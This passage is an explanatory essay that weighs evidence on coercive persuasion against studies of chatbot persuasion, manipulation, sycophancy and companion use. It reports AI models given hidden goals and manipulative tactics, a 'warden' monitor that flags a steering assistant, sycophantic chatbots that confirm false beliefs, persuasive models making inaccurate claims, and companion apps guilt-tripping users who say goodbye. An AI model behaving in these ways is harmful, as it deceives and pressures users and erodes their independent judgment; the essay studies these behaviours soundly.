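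The answers were highly consistent, meaning that people who reported one kind of control tended to report the others. Statistical analysis found one main pattern, which accounted for 35% of the variation in answers. Hassan named it "authoritarian control" and concluded that the survey validated his model.

That conclusion goes well beyond the data. Consistent answers show that the statements belong together, not that the groups overcame anyone's will. To test that, Hassan would have needed a proper comparison group and independent evidence of what had happened to people. The single pattern also gives little support for dividing control into behaviour, information, thought and emotion. And 71% of respondents had grown up in their group, many of them as Mormons or Jehovah's Witnesses, so the survey provides very little evidence about how adults change their beliefs.

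Introvigne makes the criticism of the sample most forcefully, objecting that people who already saw themselves as victims were bound to recognise their experience in the model. Introvigne, Bitter Winter and Hassan are all parties to this dispute. Introvigne founded CESNUR, a network of scholars of new religions that has long opposed the anti-cult movement and publishes Bitter Winter, a magazine. Hassan is a former member who counsels other former members and wants courts to accept his model. Introvigne is right about the sample, though, because Hassan himself says that people familiar with his work may have been more likely to respond.

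Psychologists in Spain have built better instruments by asking about abuse instead of mind control. An older questionnaire, the Group Psychological Abuse Scale, came from a study of 308 former members of 101 groups, according to Psychiatric Times. It included a statement that the group used "mind control", which assumes what is in dispute. For their 2017 scale, Saldaña and colleagues wrote 92 items about specific acts, such as cutting someone off from family, and reduced them to 31 after a trial with 17 former members. They gave the scale to 138 people who said they had belonged to abusive groups. Scores agreed with those on the older questionnaire, and people who had sought counselling after leaving reported more abuse. But organisations that warn the public about such groups supplied two-thirds of the sample, and the study did not include former members of ordinary groups for comparison.

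*Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* (Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira, 2023) later filled that gap with a scale of abuse that members commit against each other. The researchers gave it to 946 victims and 534 non-victims, all former members of various groups. The scale distinguished victims from non-victims very well, and higher scores went with more psychological distress.

These are improvements on Hassan's survey, but they still depend on people's memories of groups they have left, and someone who is angry at a group may report both more abuse and more distress. The scales also measure how groups treated people, not whether the treatment changed their beliefs. A court considering undue influence may find information about the treatment more useful, since tactics are among the things it has to examine.

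Nobody knows how common group psychological abuse is. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues, 2026) found no prevalence figures for Europe, and the latest estimate for North America, 2.5 million people, is nearly 20 years old. Nearly half of the 232 Italian psychologists surveyed for the paper had dealt professionally with people involved in abusive groups.

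### Whether the change lasts

The beliefs that captors forced on people mostly faded. The airmen took back their confessions when they came home, although they did so under threat of prosecution. Most of the 21 Americans who chose to live in China had left by the mid-1960s. This fits Schein's account of refreezing.

Psychiatrists recognise that coercive persuasion can do lasting damage. The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5 (2013), lists "identity disturbance due to prolonged and intense coercive persuasion" among its examples of "other specified dissociative disorder". It describes people whose sense of identity changes, or who come to question it, after experiences such as torture, long political imprisonment or recruitment by a cult. The entry shows that psychiatrists think such patients exist, and supporters of the theory cite it as official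 recognition. But it is only one example in a category for conditions that fit nowhere else, and it has no detailed criteria. Very similar wording had been in the manual since 1980, so the entry does not reflect a later breakthrough in research. It also concerns confusion about identity, which can last long after a person has dropped every belief the captors taught.

Beliefs lasted best among people who had not been held captive. In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), Galanter studied 66 people who had left the church. Twenty-three had serious emotional problems after leaving, but the group as a whole seemed stable after an average of 3.8 years. Although 61% thought Moon had had a bad effect on members, most still felt considerable loyalty to the church and its beliefs. The exceptions were mainly people who had been through deprogramming. This is evidence that a group can change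 people's beliefs for years, but ordinary persuasion can do that too, and these former members had been free to leave.

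## How far chatbots change minds

Researchers know much more about how one conversation with a chatbot affects people's opinions than about what prison did to Lifton's subjects. This is because they can easily pay volunteers to talk to a chatbot but can't lock people up to test coercive persuasion.

In most of the experiments, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare them with a control group that had no such conversation and report the difference in points. An effect of 10 points is an average, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Everyone might have moved from 40 to 50, or a few people might have moved a long way while the rest stayed where they were.

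### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 9 points in conversation, but by only 6.1 points when they read a 200-word message it had written.

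The researchers gave the models different strategies to see which worked best. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than no strategy, including moral reframing, in which the persuader recasts an argument to fit the listener's values.

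Training for persuasion also made the chatbots more persuasive. The team built a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the user saw the one predicted to change their mind most. The second model works like the reward models used in ordinary training, but it scores belief change instead of user approval. Freely available models changed minds by 7.3 points without it and by 2.3 points more with it. It also made one small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but it added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models.

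A model's size mattered less than how its developer trained it. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one. This counts against Lemov's idea of hyper-persuasion, which depends partly on using people's own data to address them individually. However, the models had only people's answers to a short questionnaire, such as their age, their politics and the reasons for their opinion. A companion app may have months of private conversations to draw on, and nobody has tested personalisation based on those in an experiment of this size.

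The most persuasive settings also tended to produce the least accurate information. Of the 466,769 claims that the team checked, 81% were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

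The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model was no more persuasive after it was explicitly told to make things up. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, offers a likelier explanation in *How do AI models persuade?* A model that tries to cite as many facts as possible may run out of reliable ones and start using less reliable ones.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

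Choosing a candidate matters more to most people than agreeing with a policy statement. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) had chatbots talk to voters about the candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), the chatbots changed voters' minds, with effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. But the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments on other people, which makes the comparison less reliable.

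Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with advertisements. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants. In the first, some people watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds and others chatted with one of four models. The chatbots added 20.3 points to the share of people in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and the video added 13.5. The chatbots also added 13.6 points to opposition to raising the minimum wage. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers used an earlier experiment to estimate its effect at 5.9 points.

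In the second experiment, the chatbots argued against whatever view each person already held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over the most people, with an effect of 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the fewest, with 11.8.

These effects look larger than those in *Science* partly because Chen and colleagues counted people on each side instead of averaging their ratings. Someone who moved from neutral to mild support counted as much as someone who reversed a firm opinion. Some of the chatbots' advantage over the video may also come from holding people's attention for longer, since they typically wrote more than 600 words to each person.

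### Chatbots against expert humans

An advertisement can't answer questions, so outperforming one is a weak test of a chatbot's persuasiveness. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

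The first three experiments concerned ten policies in the UK, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers tried hard to give the human persuaders a fair chance:

| Human persuaders | Help they received | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
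| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues, about eight hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice, £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, although the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for luck.

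The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and it then tied exactly with the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p, more than three times as much. The AI mainly told people what a donation would achieve.

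Chatbots can also get people to take political action. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study of 14,779 UK adults in which about 40% signed a real petition after a chat of roughly ten minutes, compared with about 21% otherwise. Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are real decisions, but people give up very little in making them, far less than Pritler did when he gave away almost all his savings.

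### How long the effects last

Most of the change wears off. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the study of experts, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

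The change in donations did not last either. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

An effect of 1.9 points is small but remarkable after a single 14-minute conversation. Its persistence also suggests that people had not simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so months later. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, and experiments lasting weeks have mostly measured other things, such as loneliness and dependence.

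### Whether supplying more information is ordinary persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI beat the experts because it supplied more information faster. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

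This is good evidence but not proof, because slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and made people wait, and they said they felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. Chen and colleagues found that instructions to use information made Claude more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. In their conversations, heavy use of named sources and figures had no clear link with opinion change, while urging people to do something specific had the strongest link. These results don't directly contradict the explanation, because a model can make many claims without citing sources. But the number of claims is a better explanation of why chatbots are more persuasive than people than of why one chatbot is more persuasive than another. It also explains changes in opinion better than changes in action, since an earlier study that Hackenburg and colleagues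 cite found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act politically.

If the explanation is right, the influence looks much like ordinary persuasion. Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies how AI affects society, describes persuasion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The chatbots gave reasons, and participants could end the conversation after two exchanges. This influence doesn't fit the *Odorizzi* judges' definition of undue influence, because the chatbots worked by convincing people.

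People were very bad at inspecting the reasons. In the study of experts, false claims were about as closely linked with persuasion as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied. At full speed the AI made a claim roughly every 23 seconds, and few people could check claims at that rate. So the influence does badly on one test of fair persuasion, which is whether it would work just as well if the claims were false.

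Human persuaders benefit from the same weakness, though. Those who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and few would accuse a debater of manipulation just for knowing a lot of statistics. The AI's effect also did not fade faster than the humans' effect. It might have if the AI had merely overwhelmed people before they could think, because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

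Whether this is manipulation therefore depends mostly on how much care the operator takes to keep the chatbot accurate, which users may not be able to tell from the conversation. A charity that checks what its chatbot says about malaria nets is persuading people. But a campaign that trains a model to win arguments and ignores how often it is wrong comes close to the carelessness Klenk counts as manipulation.

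### Manipulation on instruction

Google DeepMind has tested what happens when a chatbot is instructed to manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. Its definition of manipulation follows that of El-Sayed and colleagues.

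Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictional investment funds, or chose between two fictional food supplements. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it using particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or a false sense of urgency. A second group talked to a model with a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards.

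In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. The extra manipulation often made no difference to what people believed or did. On public policy, both models changed more minds than the cards did, but the two models did not differ significantly. In some cases the manipulative instructions did make the model more effective, such as at strengthening people's existing preference for a fund or getting them to switch supplements.

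Some of the tactics may have backfired. Users were less likely to adopt the chatbot's position if it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it disparaged other people or made users doubt what was happening around them. Theories of coercive persuasion also emphasise distrust of outsiders. However, these associations are weak evidence, because the researchers looked at many tactics and outcomes without correcting for chance findings.

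Both models had a goal that was hidden from the user. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so by their definition the researchers were comparing crude manipulation with a subtler kind, and the results don't show that manipulation doesn't work. The researchers also couldn't ethically do participants any real harm, so nobody stood to lose more than a small bonus.

### Influence that nobody intended

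A chatbot may influence people even when it isn't arguing for a position. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wanted to stay. Each person advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one.

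For the second dilemma only, 150 of the participants first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote any values or recommend a decision. The other 50 read a fixed text in which an AI set out the considerations on both sides.

After the conversation, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect, and was similar for all three chatbots. It arose mainly because people emphasized values such as achievement and power more. They did not report caring much less about others. The difference had disappeared by the third dilemma, which they tackled without AI.

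The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may account for some of the shift. The researchers did not show that the shift changed the advice people gave, although the advice borrowed words and ideas from the chatbot each person had talked to. Still, a temporary shift could matter if someone makes a lasting decision straight after the conversation, such as accepting a job. This kind of influence is closer to that of a friend who happens to talk a lot about careers than to manipulation as usually defined, since nobody intended it and it involved no false belief.

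People's opinion of a chatbot is a poor guide to how much it has influenced them. In Rahman and colleagues' study, users who rated their chatbot highly did not shift detectably more than others. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots with different personalities that asked for a charity donation. Personality as a whole made no difference to people's decisions, but those who talked to a pessimistic chatbot tended to give more, even though they trusted it less and felt worse.

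### What weakens the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues cite research which found that telling people a message came from an AI did not make it less persuasive. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

A second AI that warns the user appears to work much better. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people use an AI assistant to decide whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to give a coding program. In two of these four decisions, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose a high-fee fund. For about half the participants, a "warden" model read the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation, but it could not block anything the assistant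 wrote.

People made the choice the assistant was secretly steering them toward 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. Some might have made the same choice without any AI, so the 65.4% figure probably overstates the assistant's influence. It also looks large beside the effects on political opinion because people were choosing between invented candidates and funds they had no earlier views about.

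The warden was less capable than the assistant it monitored, which is encouraging for efforts to supervise more advanced models. But it also made people suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it sometimes flagged a fair discussion of the candidates as an attempt to steer the user, and its protective effect in that task was too small to rule out chance.

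The warden's role is roughly that of an independent adviser to someone making a large gift. It would be least likely to help the people the undue influence claim is about, because someone who has come to rely on a chatbot as a friend might ignore the warnings or switch them off. The participants, by contrast, had known their assistants for only a few minutes.

### From paid volunteers to daily life

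The biggest doubt about all these experiments is whether people would choose to have such conversations with a chatbot. The participants were mostly paid volunteers, and they read long political arguments because that was the task. AISI says it is unclear how much people would do this outside an experiment. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, concludes that the AI's advantage over professionals probably does not carry over to the real world, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of large-scale AI persuasion outside the laboratory. But an average shift of a point or two would be hard to detect in an election, so the lack of visible effects is only weak evidence that there are none.

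The experiments could also underestimate the influence of heavy chatbot use. Participants met a stranger and usually discussed an issue once. Heavy users return to the same chatbot for months, often to talk about their own lives, and they may trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective, so friends and doctors might be more persuasive than the strangers in their study. The same could be true of a familiar chatbot.

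Averages may also hide large effects on a few people. Some evidence on political opinions counts against this. Personalising arguments helps much less than it would if people differed greatly in what persuades them, and the AI had a clear lead over human persuaders in nearly all of the 49 overlapping subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. But an isolated or seriously ill person would barely affect such figures. If a chatbot moved one participant in a hundred by 50 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be half a point. Most researchers would call that negligible, although an undue influence case would be about that one participant.

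## What heavy chatbot use does to users

Persuasion experiments measure how much a chatbot changes people's views on topics that researchers have picked. They don't show what people ask chatbots at home, or how often the answers mislead them. A company that runs a chatbot can look for this in its own records. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did so in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

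### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a local forest.

- Reality distortion: the chatbot leads her to believe that the site is poor scrubland, when endangered species live there.
- Value judgment distortion: she knows the facts, but she adopts the chatbot's view of how much the forest matters in place of her own.
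- Action distortion: she knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but she submits a public comment that the chatbot wrote and that doesn't express her position.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion, or whether a conversation could lead to it. They counted distortion as actual only when the user wrote something that showed it, such as regret over a message or an account of acting on a false belief.

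They also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not distortions themselves but might make distortion more likely:

- Authority projection: the user treats the chatbot's judgment as superior. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions.
- Attachment: the user treats the chatbot as a close friend or romantic partner, sometimes with an anniversary date.
- Reliance and dependency: the user struggles to manage daily life without the chatbot. Some asked it whether to shower or eat first.
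- Vulnerability: the user is isolated, in distress or going through a crisis.

Vulnerability and authority projection resemble two of California's four factors for undue influence, though many of these users treated Claude as an authority when it had not claimed to be one.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels, because a conversation the model rated "severe" could count as a match even if a person rated it "moderate".

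Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distortion of value judgments or actions was rarer. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one conversation in 300. The researchers found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. They detected no actual distortion of value judgments.

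These averages combine topics with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. Software made up around 40% of all use, which pulls the overall rate down. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to talk about a failing marriage therefore faces a much higher risk than average.

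Claude distorted reality mainly by agreeing too readily with what users already suspected, most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. It seldom made things up. Users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and most of these exchanges became more distorted as they went on. Some users lost touch with reality altogether. Users who wanted a value judgment typically asked Claude to judge a partner or relative, and it used labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Those who wanted help with what to do asked for complete messages to send to someone they were dating, and some wrote that "it wasn't me" after sending them.

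Potential for distortion was generally more common when amplifying factors were more severe. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actual distortion. Theories of coercive persuasion would predict this, since they give dependence a central role, but it is only a correlation. A person in crisis may hold more false beliefs and also rely more on a chatbot, without the reliance having caused the beliefs.

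### Why users approve of distorted answers

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval was also above average when users had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when their actions or value judgments had been distorted, probably because the signs of this often included regret. Users can notice that they have sent a message they didn't mean, but they can't tell that a belief is false by how it feels.

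These ratings matter because companies may train models on them, as OpenAI did before it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models had the same bias. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distortion, choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not change the rate of distorting answers much. So this reward model did not reproduce the users' bias or correct for it.

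Distortion potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The models, the people who leave ratings, or both may have changed. For example, as chatbots make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, and personal conversations would then make up a larger share of rated conversations.

### What single conversations cannot show

The study counted conversations rather than people. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. These could have come from 1,140 people who each had one such conversation, or from 50 people who had about 23 each. The claim about undue influence mostly concerns people like the second group, and the data can't show whether they exist.

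The figures for actual distortion probably miss some cases, because people who regret a decision a week later may never tell the chatbot. They may also wrongly include others, because a transcript does not show what the user believed the day before. A person who arrived with a false belief and had it confirmed may look much like one who acquired it from Claude. The figures also aren't compared with what friends would have said, and friends take sides too; some would also have called the partner a narcissist.

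### Experiments on sycophancy

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models requests for advice, accounts of quarrels and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than humans did. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they are in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The forum is sometimes wrong, but probably not often enough to account for that figure.

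The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Half the conditions used a sycophantic model, which affirmed users about as often as leading commercial products do, and the other half used a model that did not. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

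In a related experiment with 801 people, these judgments did not differ significantly depending on whether the researchers said a reply came from a person or an AI.

One weakness of this comparison is that the less agreeable model may have talked some people out of their position, so part of the gap may come from its honesty rather than the other model's flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this by using a neutral chatbot that gave several perspectives and neither agreed nor disagreed. They also followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot.

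By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice. But they did not come to rate themselves significantly more highly than the average person. They also spent no less time with other people, so they were not isolated in Schein's sense of losing contact with anyone who might disagree.

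### Trials lasting a month

Most worries about heavy use concern months of it, but the longest randomized trials of how chatbots affect loneliness and dependence have lasted a month. Researchers can randomly assign people to a kind of chatbot much more easily than to a habit of using it for hours, so the trials' results need careful reading.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. These assignments made very little difference. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, for example, people assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points higher than those who could talk about anything. This comparison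 is not purely random, because the researchers adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which the assignments affected.

Critics of chatbots usually quote a different result, that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how much time to spend, so someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more because of the breakup. The average user also spent only 5.3 minutes a day on it, and the heaviest averaged less than 28 minutes, so the trial included nobody like the person described in the claim.

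Other surveys of users also find weak or uneven links. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) reports that lonelier users of companion apps had slightly longer sessions (r = 0.101). Session length accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness, and frequency of use had no significant link with it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a paper connected with the MIT trial, analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

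*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to showing cause and effect by changing the chatbot's character. The researchers worked out a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that makes a model more relationship-seeking when added to its internal calculations. The model then jokes, describes feelings and experiences as if it had them, and expresses interest in the user. Subtracting the vector makes the model cold and formal. The researchers could set the dose by multiplying the vector by any number from −1 to +1.

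Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Each person talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics. Only some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Yet users grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. They felt sadder than users of the cold versions when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it, and here users' wanting grew as their liking faded.

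About 23% of participants showed that combination, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who talk to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the conversations are also personal instead of political. "Dependency" is a strong word for trends in people's ratings after a few minutes' chat a day, since nobody in the study was diagnosed with anything. The results are still worrying, because attachment peaked at a dose of about 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 already behaved like a model at a dose of about 0.3.

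Compared with the cold chatbots, the warm ones neither improved nor damaged people's emotional or social health over the month. People assigned personal conversations ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To see whether personal conversations had caused harm, the researchers compared both groups, without randomisation, with 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The personal group did no worse than these people and the politics group did better, so personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

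A month with a warm chatbot also raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by about 5 points, although most people still thought they were not. A single conversation had no such effect. The change was modest, but it came from repeated contact rather than from instructions for the chatbots to argue that AI is conscious. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

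### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

One mark of ordinary persuasion is that people are free to leave, and some companion apps put mild pressure on users to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examines how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers used a language model to play the user, which sent a goodbye message after exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

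Some replies appealed to the fear of missing out by hinting that the user would learn or receive something by staying. Others suggested that the companion would suffer if the user abandoned it. Some asked questions that seemed to demand an answer, and some continued the conversation as if the user had not said goodbye.

A companion that suggests it will be hurt when the user closes the app is manipulative by most philosophical accounts. It gives the user a reason to feel guilty that probably doesn't exist, which fits the account of manipulation as trickery, and the guilt also works as pressure. China's rules on companion services forbid much the same thing. But a user who closes the app feels only a moment of guilt, while people who leave the groups Hassan describes may lose their families. The guilt might be stronger for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year,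 which tests with a simulated user can't measure.

### How many people have an AI companion

In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. In a survey of young people in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

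Adults are not very different. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT. However, that figure includes anyone who did so even once, and only 4% did so daily.

The Gallup figures also suggest that most companion users are not isolated. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the other 7% had an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friend. Companion users' extra loneliness could be a result of using AI or the reason they started.

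### The case that heavy use is a free and often good choice

Defenders of chatbots reply that adults spend their time on these products because they like them, and that a lonely person with a chatbot may be better off than a lonely person without one. People seem to know at least partly what they are choosing. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say it gave objective advice.

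A person's choice alone does not show whether they were unduly influenced. Pritler's gift to his neighbour was his own idea, and many converts to the Unification Church felt better for joining. But Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a lasting and genuine wish to defer to someone else, and that deferring is not harmful in itself.

Good evidence shows that chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely than a control group. Loneliness fell over the week in the control group too, so some of the improvement came from taking part in a study.

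Longer trials have found smaller effects. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks ended up about as lonely as people who played word games. After one and two weeks, they also had a stronger wish to connect with other people, the opposite of what would be expected if the chatbot were isolating them. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial of nearly 300 first-term students, led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia. Texting a randomly chosen fellow student made participants less lonely, but chatting with a supportive AI companion helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

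A Stanford team surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *千万别随便跟AI掏心窝子，斯坦福研究揭露了一个扎心真相* (2026), heavy users who found the activity meaningful reported high well-being. Among people with few real friends, those who talked to chatbots more reported lower well-being, especially if they were looking for companionship. The survey can't show whether heavy use or low well-being came first, but it suggests that hours of use are a poor measure of risk without knowledge of the rest of a person's life.

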